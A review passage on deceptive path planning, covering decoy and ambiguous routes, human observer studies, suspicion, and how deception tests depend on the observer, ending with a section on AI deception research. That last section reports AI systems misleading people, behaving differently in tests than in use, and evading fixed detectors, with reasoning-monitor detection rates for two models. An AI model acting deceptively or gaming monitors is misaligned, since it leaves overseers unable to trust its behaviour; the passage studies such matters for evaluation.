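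In that experiment, the attacker initially gives the first asset a 20% probability of being real. The defender's opening allocation goes to that asset 71% of the time if it is real and 16% of the time if it is the decoy. An attacker who sees an opening allocation to the first asset therefore raises its probability to 53%. At exactly that probability, the attacker has no reason at a later junction to prefer attacking one asset over the other. Overall, deception improved the defender's result by 19% compared with a game in which the attacker knows the real asset.

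The target was 53% instead of 50% because the two assets had different payoffs. The researchers call this *purposeful deception*. The defender creates only as much doubt as it needs to influence the attacker's decision.

*Deception and Counter Deception in Adversarial Graph Traversal Game* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and Shishika, 2026) studies a game in which the mover hides its goal and the observer hides which roads she can penalize. The paper first considers a case where only the mover has a secret, and its two goals have prior probabilities of 60% and 40%. A mover bound for the likelier goal took its own best route 89% of the time and otherwise started out on the route for the less likely goal. A mover bound for the less likely goal copied one bound for the likelier goal 81% of the time.

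An observer who sees the start of the more common route gives the likelier goal a probability of 62%, barely above its prior. The mover's expected travel cost fell from 19.6 to 14.5 because the observer had to choose which roads to obstruct before she knew where the mover was going. Movers bound for either goal now mix their routes, whereas in the 2025 game only those bound for the likelier goal do.

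When only the observer had a secret, she kept the mover's belief about her abilities at its 80/20 prior. Moving it to 50/50 would have made the mover more uncertain, but it wouldn't have helped her make the journey expensive.

Hiding its goal reduced the mover's expected cost by about 22% when the mover knew what the observer could do, but by only 9% when the observer's capabilities were also hidden. In the second case, the mover had to choose routes that were safe against both kinds of observer, which left it less freedom to choose the ones that hid its goal best.

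## When does deception aimed at a naive observer still work?

A strategic observer must know how movers behave or be able to work it out. Someone who watches an unfamiliar robot make one journey usually can't do either, and may not think about deception at all. Decoy paths work well against such observers.

### One look at one path

In three of their studies, Dragan and colleagues showed each person a video of a robot heading for one of two goals. The video stopped partway, and the person guessed the goal and rated their confidence. Each person saw only one video, so they had no earlier ones to learn from.

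One study compared a straight path to the true goal with three decoy paths, one drawn by a volunteer, one by an animator, and one produced by a planning program. Among the 234 people whose answers counted, all three decoys caused significantly more wrong guesses than the straight path. The decoys differed most from each other near the end of the journey. By then, 65% of the people who saw the program's smooth curve picked the right goal, but the volunteer's path, which hovered around the false goal before leaving it, still misled people.

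Another study, with 313 people, compared the decoy, ambiguous and switching paths at six points along each path. The decoy misled people most, followed by the ambiguous path and then the switching path, with significant differences between all three. The decoy and ambiguous paths both worked better than the recognizer had predicted. Many people who saw the ambiguous path were unsure of the goal, as intended, but a surprising number were very confident that the robot was "clearly" heading for one of the goals, even though it was moving straight up the middle.

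The third study used a real robot arm reaching for one of two bottles. The decoy again misled more of the 120 participants than the direct reach did. The participants it fooled gave explanations that closely resembled naive goal recognition, saying that the first movement looked inefficient for a robot that wanted the other bottle.

Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, tested a planner that searches for the best decoy path on the whole map, where the program of Dragan and colleagues bends a straight path little by little. They recruited 320 people online and showed each of them 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of one path across a 9-by-9 grid with obstacles and two goals. The new planner's path caused wrong guesses about ten times as often as the shortest path, and twice as often as the gradually bent one. Simply visiting the false goal first, as Masters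 and Sardina had suggested, also did significantly better than bending. (The test statistics in the paper for this experiment fit a design with three planners and 240 people, which was the second experiment, so the ratios are a safer guide.)

The simple rule failed in the second experiment, which had four goals. The rule was to visit the false goal nearest the true one, but that false goal was already on the way, so the decoy path was just the shortest path.

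Savas and colleagues showed people only decoys, because Dragan and colleagues had already found them more deceptive than ambiguous paths. The Savas experiment therefore adds no new evidence about which kind works better.

### Does a warning help?

Chen, Savas and colleagues (2022), in *Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation*, compared decoys and ambiguous behaviour again. In their study, 317 people watched parts of a team's journey and guessed which two of three destinations the team would occupy. The researchers told half of them about the deception beforehand. In both halves, people scored worst against the decoy and next worst against the ambiguous behaviour. The warning made no consistent difference, although with only about 40 people per condition, the study could have missed a modest effect.

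A strategic observer most needs to know whether this mover exaggerates, stays ambiguous or walks honestly. A general warning that the movement may be a trick doesn't include this information, so she doesn't know whether to reverse what the movement suggests.

More specific information may not be enough either. Jackson, Barton and colleagues (2018), in *Stepovers and Signal Detection*, tested 48 female footballers, half from the Women's Super League and half recreational. The players watched clips of an opponent who either took the ball the way she first moved or stepped over it and went the other way, and were told that half the moves would be fakes. The recreational players were still more inclined than the Super League players to judge a move genuine, and were worse at telling genuine moves from fakes.

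Athletes face fakes regularly, and fakes still work on them. Güldenpenning, Kunde and Weigelt (2017), in *How to Trick Your Opponent*, reviewed 21 studies that compared deceptive with ordinary moves. In 17 of them, deceptive moves made the opponent's action harder to anticipate. The effect was usually smaller for experts than for novices, but most experts still showed it.

A fake is also more effective when it matches what the observer already expects, as Jackson, Barton and Bishop found in *Knowledge is Power?*, a study of skilled football players. The grid example shows why this may be so. If the observer starts out 80% sure of A, she still favours A after two steps left as long as she thinks fewer than 80% of movers deceive. With even priors, that threshold is 50%. A mover that knows her expectations can choose a decoy that fits them.

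### Explaining the trick away

An observer may not recognize a trick even after it has succeeded. Dragan and colleagues had 12 people play a game in which they tried to predict which of two bottles a robot arm would take, and to grab that bottle before the arm did. The arm moved directly in two practice rounds and then made a decoy reach.

Afterwards, seven people thought the robot had deceived them on purpose. Of the other five, two thought a programmer had designed the motion by hand, and three attributed it to how the arm worked. One of those three said that the robot "had to stretch its arm out".

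On a 7-point scale, people now rated the robot as significantly more of an adversary and trusted it significantly less. They also rated it as more engaging, but that difference was no longer significant after correcting for testing several ratings at once. The changes were larger among people who thought the deception was intentional. One person in that group trusted the robot as much as before because it had broken no rules.

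Twelve people are enough to show that both readings occur, but not how common each one is. The share who see intent could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 85%. The two who blamed a programmer had still noticed a design, so only three explained the trick away completely, and that share could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 57%. No group played a third honest round, so some of the lost trust could have come from losing the game.

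An innocent explanation protects the mover only if it doesn't help the observer predict the next move. Someone who thinks the arm has to swing left before it can reach right will expect it to go right the next time it swings left, so the decoy will fail even though they don't suspect deception. Something similar happened in the earlier study with the arm, where a few people guessed the right bottle from the start using mistaken arguments about how the arm's joints worked.

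### The seeker that couldn't see the tracks

The mover also needs an observer who can detect its false signals. In *Acting Deceptively*, Wagner and Arkin (2011) studied this with a hide-and-seek game in which a robot hides in one of three corridors and leaves a false trail to another. The game ends after the seeker searches one corridor.

In their simulation, the false signal could be heat, sound or visible tracks, and seekers had every combination of infrared, hearing and vision, including none. Before hiding, the hider could ask up to three questions about the seeker's sensors. It escaped 78% of the time with no questions and 95% with all three.

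The false signals had no effect on a seeker with no sensors, but only because it had no information of any kind. It missed the hider about 66% of the time, as often as a seeker picking a corridor at random would.

The other figures are close to what arithmetic gives for seekers that believe every signal they sense. Half of all seekers can sense any given signal. If those seekers always go to the wrong corridor and the rest guess, a hider that leaves one signal at random escapes ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅔ = 83% of the time. A hider that knows which sensors the seeker has can fool every seeker type except the one in eight that has none, and escapes 96% of the time. So the questions helped the hider choose a signal the seeker could sense, but the experiment provides little evidence about how to fool a seeker that doubts what it senses.

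Wagner and Arkin then ran 20 trials with two small wheeled robots. The hider had learned which coloured markers it tended to knock over on the way to each hiding place. To deceive the seeker, it knocked over the markers for one place and then went to another. It escaped in 15 trials, or 75%, which is hard to distinguish from the 67% expected by chance. But it escaped in all 13 trials in which it left the intended pattern of markers, which would happen only about once in 200 attempts if the seeker were guessing. In two of the five failures, the hider missed the markers altogether, and in the other three it knocked over one that gave away its location.

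Wagner and Arkin deliberately limited the game to single encounters, and they warn that a deception may succeed only because the victim is "a weak mark", or easily fooled.

### What suspicion costs

An observer can also make herself immune to deception by expecting movers to be inefficient. Savas and colleagues note that nobody can mislead her if she expects completely random movement, and in that case their planner takes the shortest path. But an observer with that expectation also learns nothing from honest movers.

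Suspicion is more selective, but it also causes mistakes about honest movers. *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the state of mind of an observer who is unsure of a mover's motive and thinks it may be harmful. Whether a walk alarms someone therefore depends on what they know, what they expect and how much risk they accept. The paper starts from ordinary goal recognition and marks some candidate goals as "risky", meaning that the observer fears them. Wandering becomes suspicious when it happens near one of these goals.

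In a test of this, 30 people watched videos of robots in a warehouse, robots in a hospital, and trucks and planes carrying chemicals. They were told that the robots and drivers knew someone might be watching, and that some might do harm. Participants could press one button to flag a robot or vehicle as suspicious, and then another to stop it.

People stopped between 74% and 82% of movers heading for a risky goal, depending on how the movers behaved. They took longest to flag deceptive movers, which kept breaking off to visit irrelevant places, at 30 steps on average compared with 16 for movers that went straight to a risky goal. But people also flagged 23% of the movers going straight to a safe goal, and stopped 12.6% of them.

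Whether that is too many depends on how common harmful movers are. Four fifths of the videos showed a harmful mover, so about 96% of all stops were justified. If only one mover in 100 were harmful and people pressed the buttons just as readily, they would make about 8 justified stops and 125 unjustified ones per 1,000 movers.

Liu and colleagues may have seen the same problem. They warned all 69 people in a path-planning study that the mover might hide its destination. Early in honest journeys, people on average considered some false goal more likely than the true one, which the naive recognizer never did. The researchers think people were expecting decoys. However, the study had no unwarned group for comparison, and guesses at that stage were close to random. Random guesses usually land on a false goal because false goals outnumber the true one.

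To separate suspicion from skill, Jackson and colleagues used two measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of genuine moves that a person judges genuine, and F is the share of fakes she judges genuine. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A higher d′ means she is better at telling fakes from genuine moves. A negative c means she leans towards trust, and a positive c means she leans towards suspicion.

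A hypothetical trusting observer is right about 90% of genuine moves and 50% of fakes, while a suspicious one is right about 50% of genuine moves and 90% of fakes. Both have the same sensitivity (d′ = 1.28), but their response bias (c) is −0.64 for the trusting observer and +0.64 for the suspicious one. If half of all moves are fakes, each is right 70% of the time. If only one move in ten is a fake, the trusting observer is right 86% of the time and the suspicious one 54%.

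The harm done by each kind of error also matters. In the grid example, where a share e of movers deceive, suppose that leaving B unguarded when the mover goes there does the observer nine times as much harm as the same mistake at A. After seeing the mover take two steps left, she should guard B whenever 9e is greater than 1 − e, that is, when more than 10% of movers deceive. If 15% do, she will guard the wrong goal 85% of the time but lose less on average than if she had guarded A.

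Athletes may make similar trade-offs. Handball goalkeepers tend to judge penalty throws as fakes, perhaps because missing a fake is worse than wrongly suspecting one, or because they know how often shooters fake. In savate, a French form of kick-boxing, experts reacted to feints more often than less skilled fighters. Jackson and colleagues suggest this could be a sensible bias, since ignoring a real attack is much worse than reacting to a false one.

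### Which conditions favour which side?

| Condition | Helps a mover with a simple trick | Helps the observer |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | One | Many with the same mover |
| Feedback on the true goal | None | After every journey |
| Number of plausible goals | Several | Two |
| Observer's stakes | Low | High |
| Cost of a false alarm | High | Low |

The first two conditions are linked. Feedback after a single journey comes too late to help the observer, and she learns little from repeated journeys if she never finds out where they ended. The decoy that did best in single encounters lost its lead when people saw six journeys and learned the true goal each time.

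More goals help the deceiver because an observer who rejects the apparent goal still has to choose among the others. Liu and colleagues found that their deceptive paths worked better on people with five goals than with three. In their experiment with four goals, Savas and colleagues also asked for a second guess. Their planner's path usually kept the true goal out of both guesses, while the other two planners' paths did so much less often. This would matter against an observer who can guard two places.

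The effect of stakes is harder to determine. Liu and colleagues paid participants $4 for about 12 minutes' work and acknowledge that this gave them little incentive to spot deception. A guard with more to lose would probably think harder, but she would also have good reason to be more suspicious from the start, because a valuable target attracts more deceivers.

When the stakes are high, false alarms may also be very disruptive. A guard who can check a traveller's bag in a minute can act on weak suspicion. If she has to close an airport terminal instead, she needs much stronger evidence, so a decoy that leaves her only slightly suspicious may still work.

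## What should a test of deception report when the observer can change?

On the two-goal grid, a strategy for hiding the goal can look excellent or useless depending on the observer. The table gives the average probability that an observer assigns to the true goal after two steps, so lower figures mean better deception. The two goals have equal prior probability, and movers heading for A and for B use mirror images of the same strategy.

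| Strategy | Naive observer | Observer who knows the strategy | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the decoy path | 1.8% | 100% | 8 |
| Take the decoy or the direct path, 50/50 | 50% | 50% | 4 on average |
| Go straight up first | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The decoy would rank first by a wide margin in a test with the naive observer but last in a test with the informed observer.

The two 50% averages in the middle row also mean different things. The informed observer is unsure on every journey, while the naive observer assigns the true goal a probability of 1.8% on half the journeys and 98.2% on the other half. An average alone doesn't distinguish an observer who is always unsure from one who is confidently wrong half the time.

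### Which observers do published tests use?

Masters and Sardina's 2017 definition of the problem includes the observer's model, so anyone can recompute their measures, such as the last deceptive point, with a different observer. In their own experiment, they used the same recognizer to choose and check the paths. The path through a false goal was deceptive at all six checks in all 50 problems. A shorter path, which went directly to the last point where deception was possible, was deceptive in 92% of problems at the first check and 62% at the fifth. Yet they suggested, without testing it, that the shorter path might deceive a person for longer, because someone who sees the mover reach the false goal and carry on knows at once that it isn't the destination.

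Liu and colleagues tested their paths on a naive recognizer and then on people. For the recognizer, they subtracted the true goal's probability from that of the likeliest false goal and averaged the difference along the path. It averaged −0.24 for honest paths, −0.16 for their ambiguity method, and −0.13 and −0.009 for two versions of a method that makes movement look irrational. All four are negative, so even the most deceptive mover only brought the recognizer close to a tie on average. People were easier to mislead. Three quarters of the way along the deceptive paths, they still favoured a false goal on average, while the recognizer had already switched to the true one. The researchers suspect that people take longer to work out where a route leads.

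They also acknowledge that their recognizer does not account for deception. They knew of only one suitable alternative, Masters and Sardina's recognizer for irrational movers, but they had based one of their own methods on it and wanted to keep the method and the measure somewhat separate.

*Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning* (Price, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2023) used two recognizers, neither of which allows for deception. The second also tracks landmarks, the steps every plan for a given goal must include. On ten grid problems with three candidate goals each, the first recognizer failed to rank the true goal first for 72% of an honest, optimal plan, and the second for 31%. Visiting a false goal first raised these figures to 92% and 83%, increases of 20 and 52 percentage points. This method was the most deceptive with the first recognizer but only the third most deceptive with the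 second, although the gaps between the top three were small enough to be chance.

Price and colleagues propose another score that needs no observer. They call an action deceptive if no optimal plan for the true goal would start with it from the current position. The score is the share of the plan's actions that are deceptive, divided by the share of its cost that is extra. On the two-goal grid, 4 of the decoy path's 16 steps are deceptive and half its cost is extra, so it scores 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. A path that goes one step left, four up and five right has 1 deceptive step out of 10 and a fifth of its cost is extra, so it also scores 0.1/0.2 = 0.5.

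Every detour on such a grid scores 0.5, because each step away from the goal adds exactly two steps to the path. A path without a detour scores zero. The averages that Price and colleagues report for their grid problems range from 0 to 0.5, and all fit this pattern. If it holds, each average depends only on how many of the ten plans contained a detour. Scores varied more in their other test domains. Going straight up column 4 scores zero because Price and colleagues treat an ambiguous action as truthful, although this path best hides the goal from an informed observer.

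Suttle and colleagues (2025) let the observer place an obstacle in the mover's way, and they measure how long the whole journey becomes. This gets closer to what the mover cares about. But the observer still acts on naive beliefs, and in an appendix they describe their approach as a middle ground between earlier planners and game theory.

In May 2026, Fang, Sadler and Blum still assumed a passive observer who expects optimal paths. Their paper, *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner*, presents a method that plans a few steps at a time for one or more movers. One of their measures compares the angle between the mover's direction and the true goal with the angle between its direction and the false goal. They interpret a negative score as heading more towards the false goal, although their printed formula gives the opposite sign. In one test, all 500 simulated decoy paths had negative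 scores.

This calculation doesn't include an observer, so it confirms only that the planner heads for the decoy as designed. The planner chooses partly at random, so the 500 routes differ, but they all lean toward the decoy. With two candidate goals, an observer who knew about this bias could still identify the true one.

### When the planner's model is also the judge

A planner that optimizes against a recognizer selects the path on which that recognizer makes its biggest mistakes. Scoring the path with the same recognizer only measures those mistakes again, and another observer may not make them.

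The other observer doesn't have to be suspicious. In the earlier example, the observer started out 60% sure of A and committed one unit of defence per step. A mover bound for A went one step right, up column 5, and then left to A. The naive observer put 5 units on A, but would have put 8 there if the mover had gone directly.

Now suppose she uses the same recognizer but starts out 90% sure of A. In column 5 she still gives A a probability of 55%, so she defends it throughout and puts 10 units there. The path tuned to the first observer is now worse than the honest one, even though the two observers differ only in their priors.

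### Scoring what the observer loses

Rostobaya and colleagues criticize scores based only on beliefs because they leave out how those beliefs affect what the observer does. In their 2025 Bayesian game, they instead measure the *value of information*:

value of information = (F − U) / F

F is the average defence the observer would put on the true goal if she knew which it was and the mover went straight there. U is the average she puts there without being told. A value of 25% means she loses a quarter of her defence because she doesn't know the goal. Zero means the mover gains nothing by keeping the goal secret.

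The measure gives the following results for the three strategies on the grid, where F is 8 units. The naive observer here defends whichever goal the recognizer ranks highest and splits her unit if goals tie.

| Strategy | Units on true goal, naive observer | Value of information | Units on true goal, informed observer | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always decoy | 4.5 | 44% | 16 | −100% |
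| 50/50 mix | 6.25 | 22% | 8 | 0% |
| Straight up first | 6 | 25% | 6 | 25% |

The mix and the upward path had identical belief scores after two steps, but only the upward path helps the mover against the informed observer. When the mix produces a decoy, the mover has to walk eight more steps after reaching the false goal, and the observer defends the true goal throughout. The constant decoy does even worse, because an observer who knows the habit defends the true goal for all 16 steps, twice as long as if the mover had walked straight there.

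The 44% figure also depends on the naive observer still trusting the recognizer after the mover has walked past A. If she notices that the mover has left A, she puts the remaining eight units on B and loses nothing overall.

Suttle and colleagues define the *observer value of belief* as the highest journey cost the observer expects to impose, given her beliefs. The *agent value of belief* is the cost her choice actually imposes on the mover.

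Suppose the observer can block the road to A or the road to B, and blocking a road lengthens the journey to that goal from 8 steps to 14. After two decoy steps, a naive observer gives B a probability of 1.8%, blocks A, and expects an average journey of 13.9 steps, which is the observer value. The mover is going to B, so the block doesn't lengthen its journey and the agent value is 8. If the observer had given each goal 50%, she would have expected 11 steps whichever road she blocked. The observer value is therefore lower for an ambiguous path and the agent value is lower for a decoy, which is how Suttle and colleagues interpret them. Only the agent value measures the harm to the mover.

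The results of the experiments also depended on when the observer acted. In one problem, paths planned with these measures tended to do best if she acted within the first five steps. If she acted later, planners designed for a passive observer did better. In another problem, the critical period ran from step 19 to step 30. A score averaged over the whole journey could hide such differences.

### Five ways to change the observer

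Researchers can replace the planner's own recognizer with several kinds of observer, which answer different questions.

| Observer in the test | What success would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A different fixed recognizer | The trick doesn't rely on one recognizer's quirks | Whether it fools anyone who expects deception |
| People | The trick misleads real observers in these conditions | What more practice or stronger incentives would change |
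| A program retrained on the mover's paths | The trick survives that amount of that kind of learning | Whether a better learner would see through it |
| A best response to the mover's strategy | No observer with the same information could do better | What the mover could gain from a weaker observer |
| Equilibrium play on both sides | How much secrecy is worth on this map | How either side does against other opponents |

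Tests with people need to compare deceptive movement with honest movement, because people also misread honest paths, as they did in the study by Liu and colleagues. In that study, 69 participants each judged 38 items from a pool of 480, which gives only five or six judgements per item. On maps with three goals, people identified the ambiguous mover's goal slightly more often than the honest mover's at the three-quarter mark. The difference was less than 3%, and the researchers attribute it mainly to noise.

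Retraining the observer shows whether a trick becomes less effective as the observer learns, as most did in the 400-journey experiment by Cao and colleagues. But an observer that learns poorly can make the mover look better at deception than it is. The report should therefore include how many journeys the observer saw, whether it learned the true goal each time, and whether it could use the order of past journeys.

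A test against a best-responding observer has to include the mover's strategy for every candidate goal, because the observer's probability for B depends on what movers bound for A would have done. If a planner always returns the same path for the same goal, the researcher only has to run it once with each candidate as the true goal. Masters and Sardina's problems had four candidates each, so this would take four runs per problem. If the planner chooses at random, the researcher also has to calculate or estimate how often it takes each path.

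Equilibrium play is a benchmark for these results. With even priors, the equilibrium defence on the two-goal grid averages 6 units. Against an informed observer, the upward path matches this, while the mix allows 2 units more and the constant decoy 10 more. These gaps measure how far the planner falls short. On a map where the equilibrium value of information is zero, even the best planner would save nothing against a best-responding observer, so its low score would be weak evidence about its quality.

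### The case for a fixed observer

One objection to these tests is that they take a lot of computation. Suttle and colleagues note that equilibrium strategies remain hard to compute, and they use a less flexible model of the observer so that ordinary optimization software can solve the problem. They compare their method with a planner that prepares for the worst possible obstacle, whose running time roughly doubles with each additional site where an obstacle might appear. Going from 5 sites to 10 multiplies that planner's work by about 32, but only doubles the work of their own method.

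This is a good reason not to plan every path with game theory, but a weaker reason not to use it for testing. Finding the best response to a fixed strategy is usually much easier than finding an equilibrium, and for a deterministic planner it may take only a few extra runs.

Another objection is that the worst case may never occur. An observer who sees one journey by an unfamiliar mover can't know its strategy. Suttle and colleagues also point out that planning for the worst case can make a mover too cautious when it could have influenced the observer instead. So the mover needs to know how common informed observers are.

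Which strategy is best depends heavily on the score. When the score is based on beliefs after two steps, the constant decoy beats the upward path as long as fewer than 49% of observers know the strategy. That limit falls to 13% when the score is units of defence, so a worst case that applies to one observer in seven may be enough to change which strategy is best. If the uninformed observers notice when the mover walks past A, the decoy never does better than the upward path.

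A fixed observer also makes results easier to compare. Two teams that use the same recognizer and maps can see whose planner misleads it more, but the results of Price and colleagues show how much this comparison depends on the recognizer. A best-responding observer could also serve as a common standard, since the rule for choosing her response would be the same in every test. If the real observer is a program that never changes, a fixed observer is the right choice, as long as the test uses that exact program.

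In most other cases, researchers could report two scores for each strategy, one against a naive observer and one against an observer who knows the strategy, with honest movement as a baseline for both. The first score estimates what the mover gains before observers learn its strategy, and the second estimates how much of that gain remains afterward. If the observer can act on her beliefs, both scores should measure what she loses by doing so and when she loses it.

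### Fixed detectors and AI systems

The same problem arises in tests of AI systems. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, survey how such systems mislead people and how researchers try to detect this. They contrast deceptive planners, whose designers deliberately make misleading an observer part of the objective, with deception that emerges as a side effect of training. They suggest that studying the deliberate kind can help explain the other. The comparison has limits, because a path planner has a known map and a short list of possible goals, and a language model usually has neither.

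Their definition of deception is closer to the value of information than to a belief score. They count a signal as deceptive only if the receiver acts on the resulting belief in a way that benefits, or could benefit, the sender, so a false belief that changes nobody's decision would not count.

*AI Deception* also describes the limits of static benchmarks, since a model may behave differently in use than in the test. It reviews detectors that examine a model's behaviour and others that examine its internal states, and concludes that neither kind alone is robust enough against deception that adapts. Testing a system against one fixed detector shows only how it performs against that detector.

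For example, the survey cites monitoring of models' written reasoning that detected deception at a rate of 2.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking, compared with 4.8% for its predecessor, o3. The lower rate could mean that the newer model deceived less often, or that the monitor missed more of its deception. The percentages alone don't show which is true, but a second detector that works differently could help.
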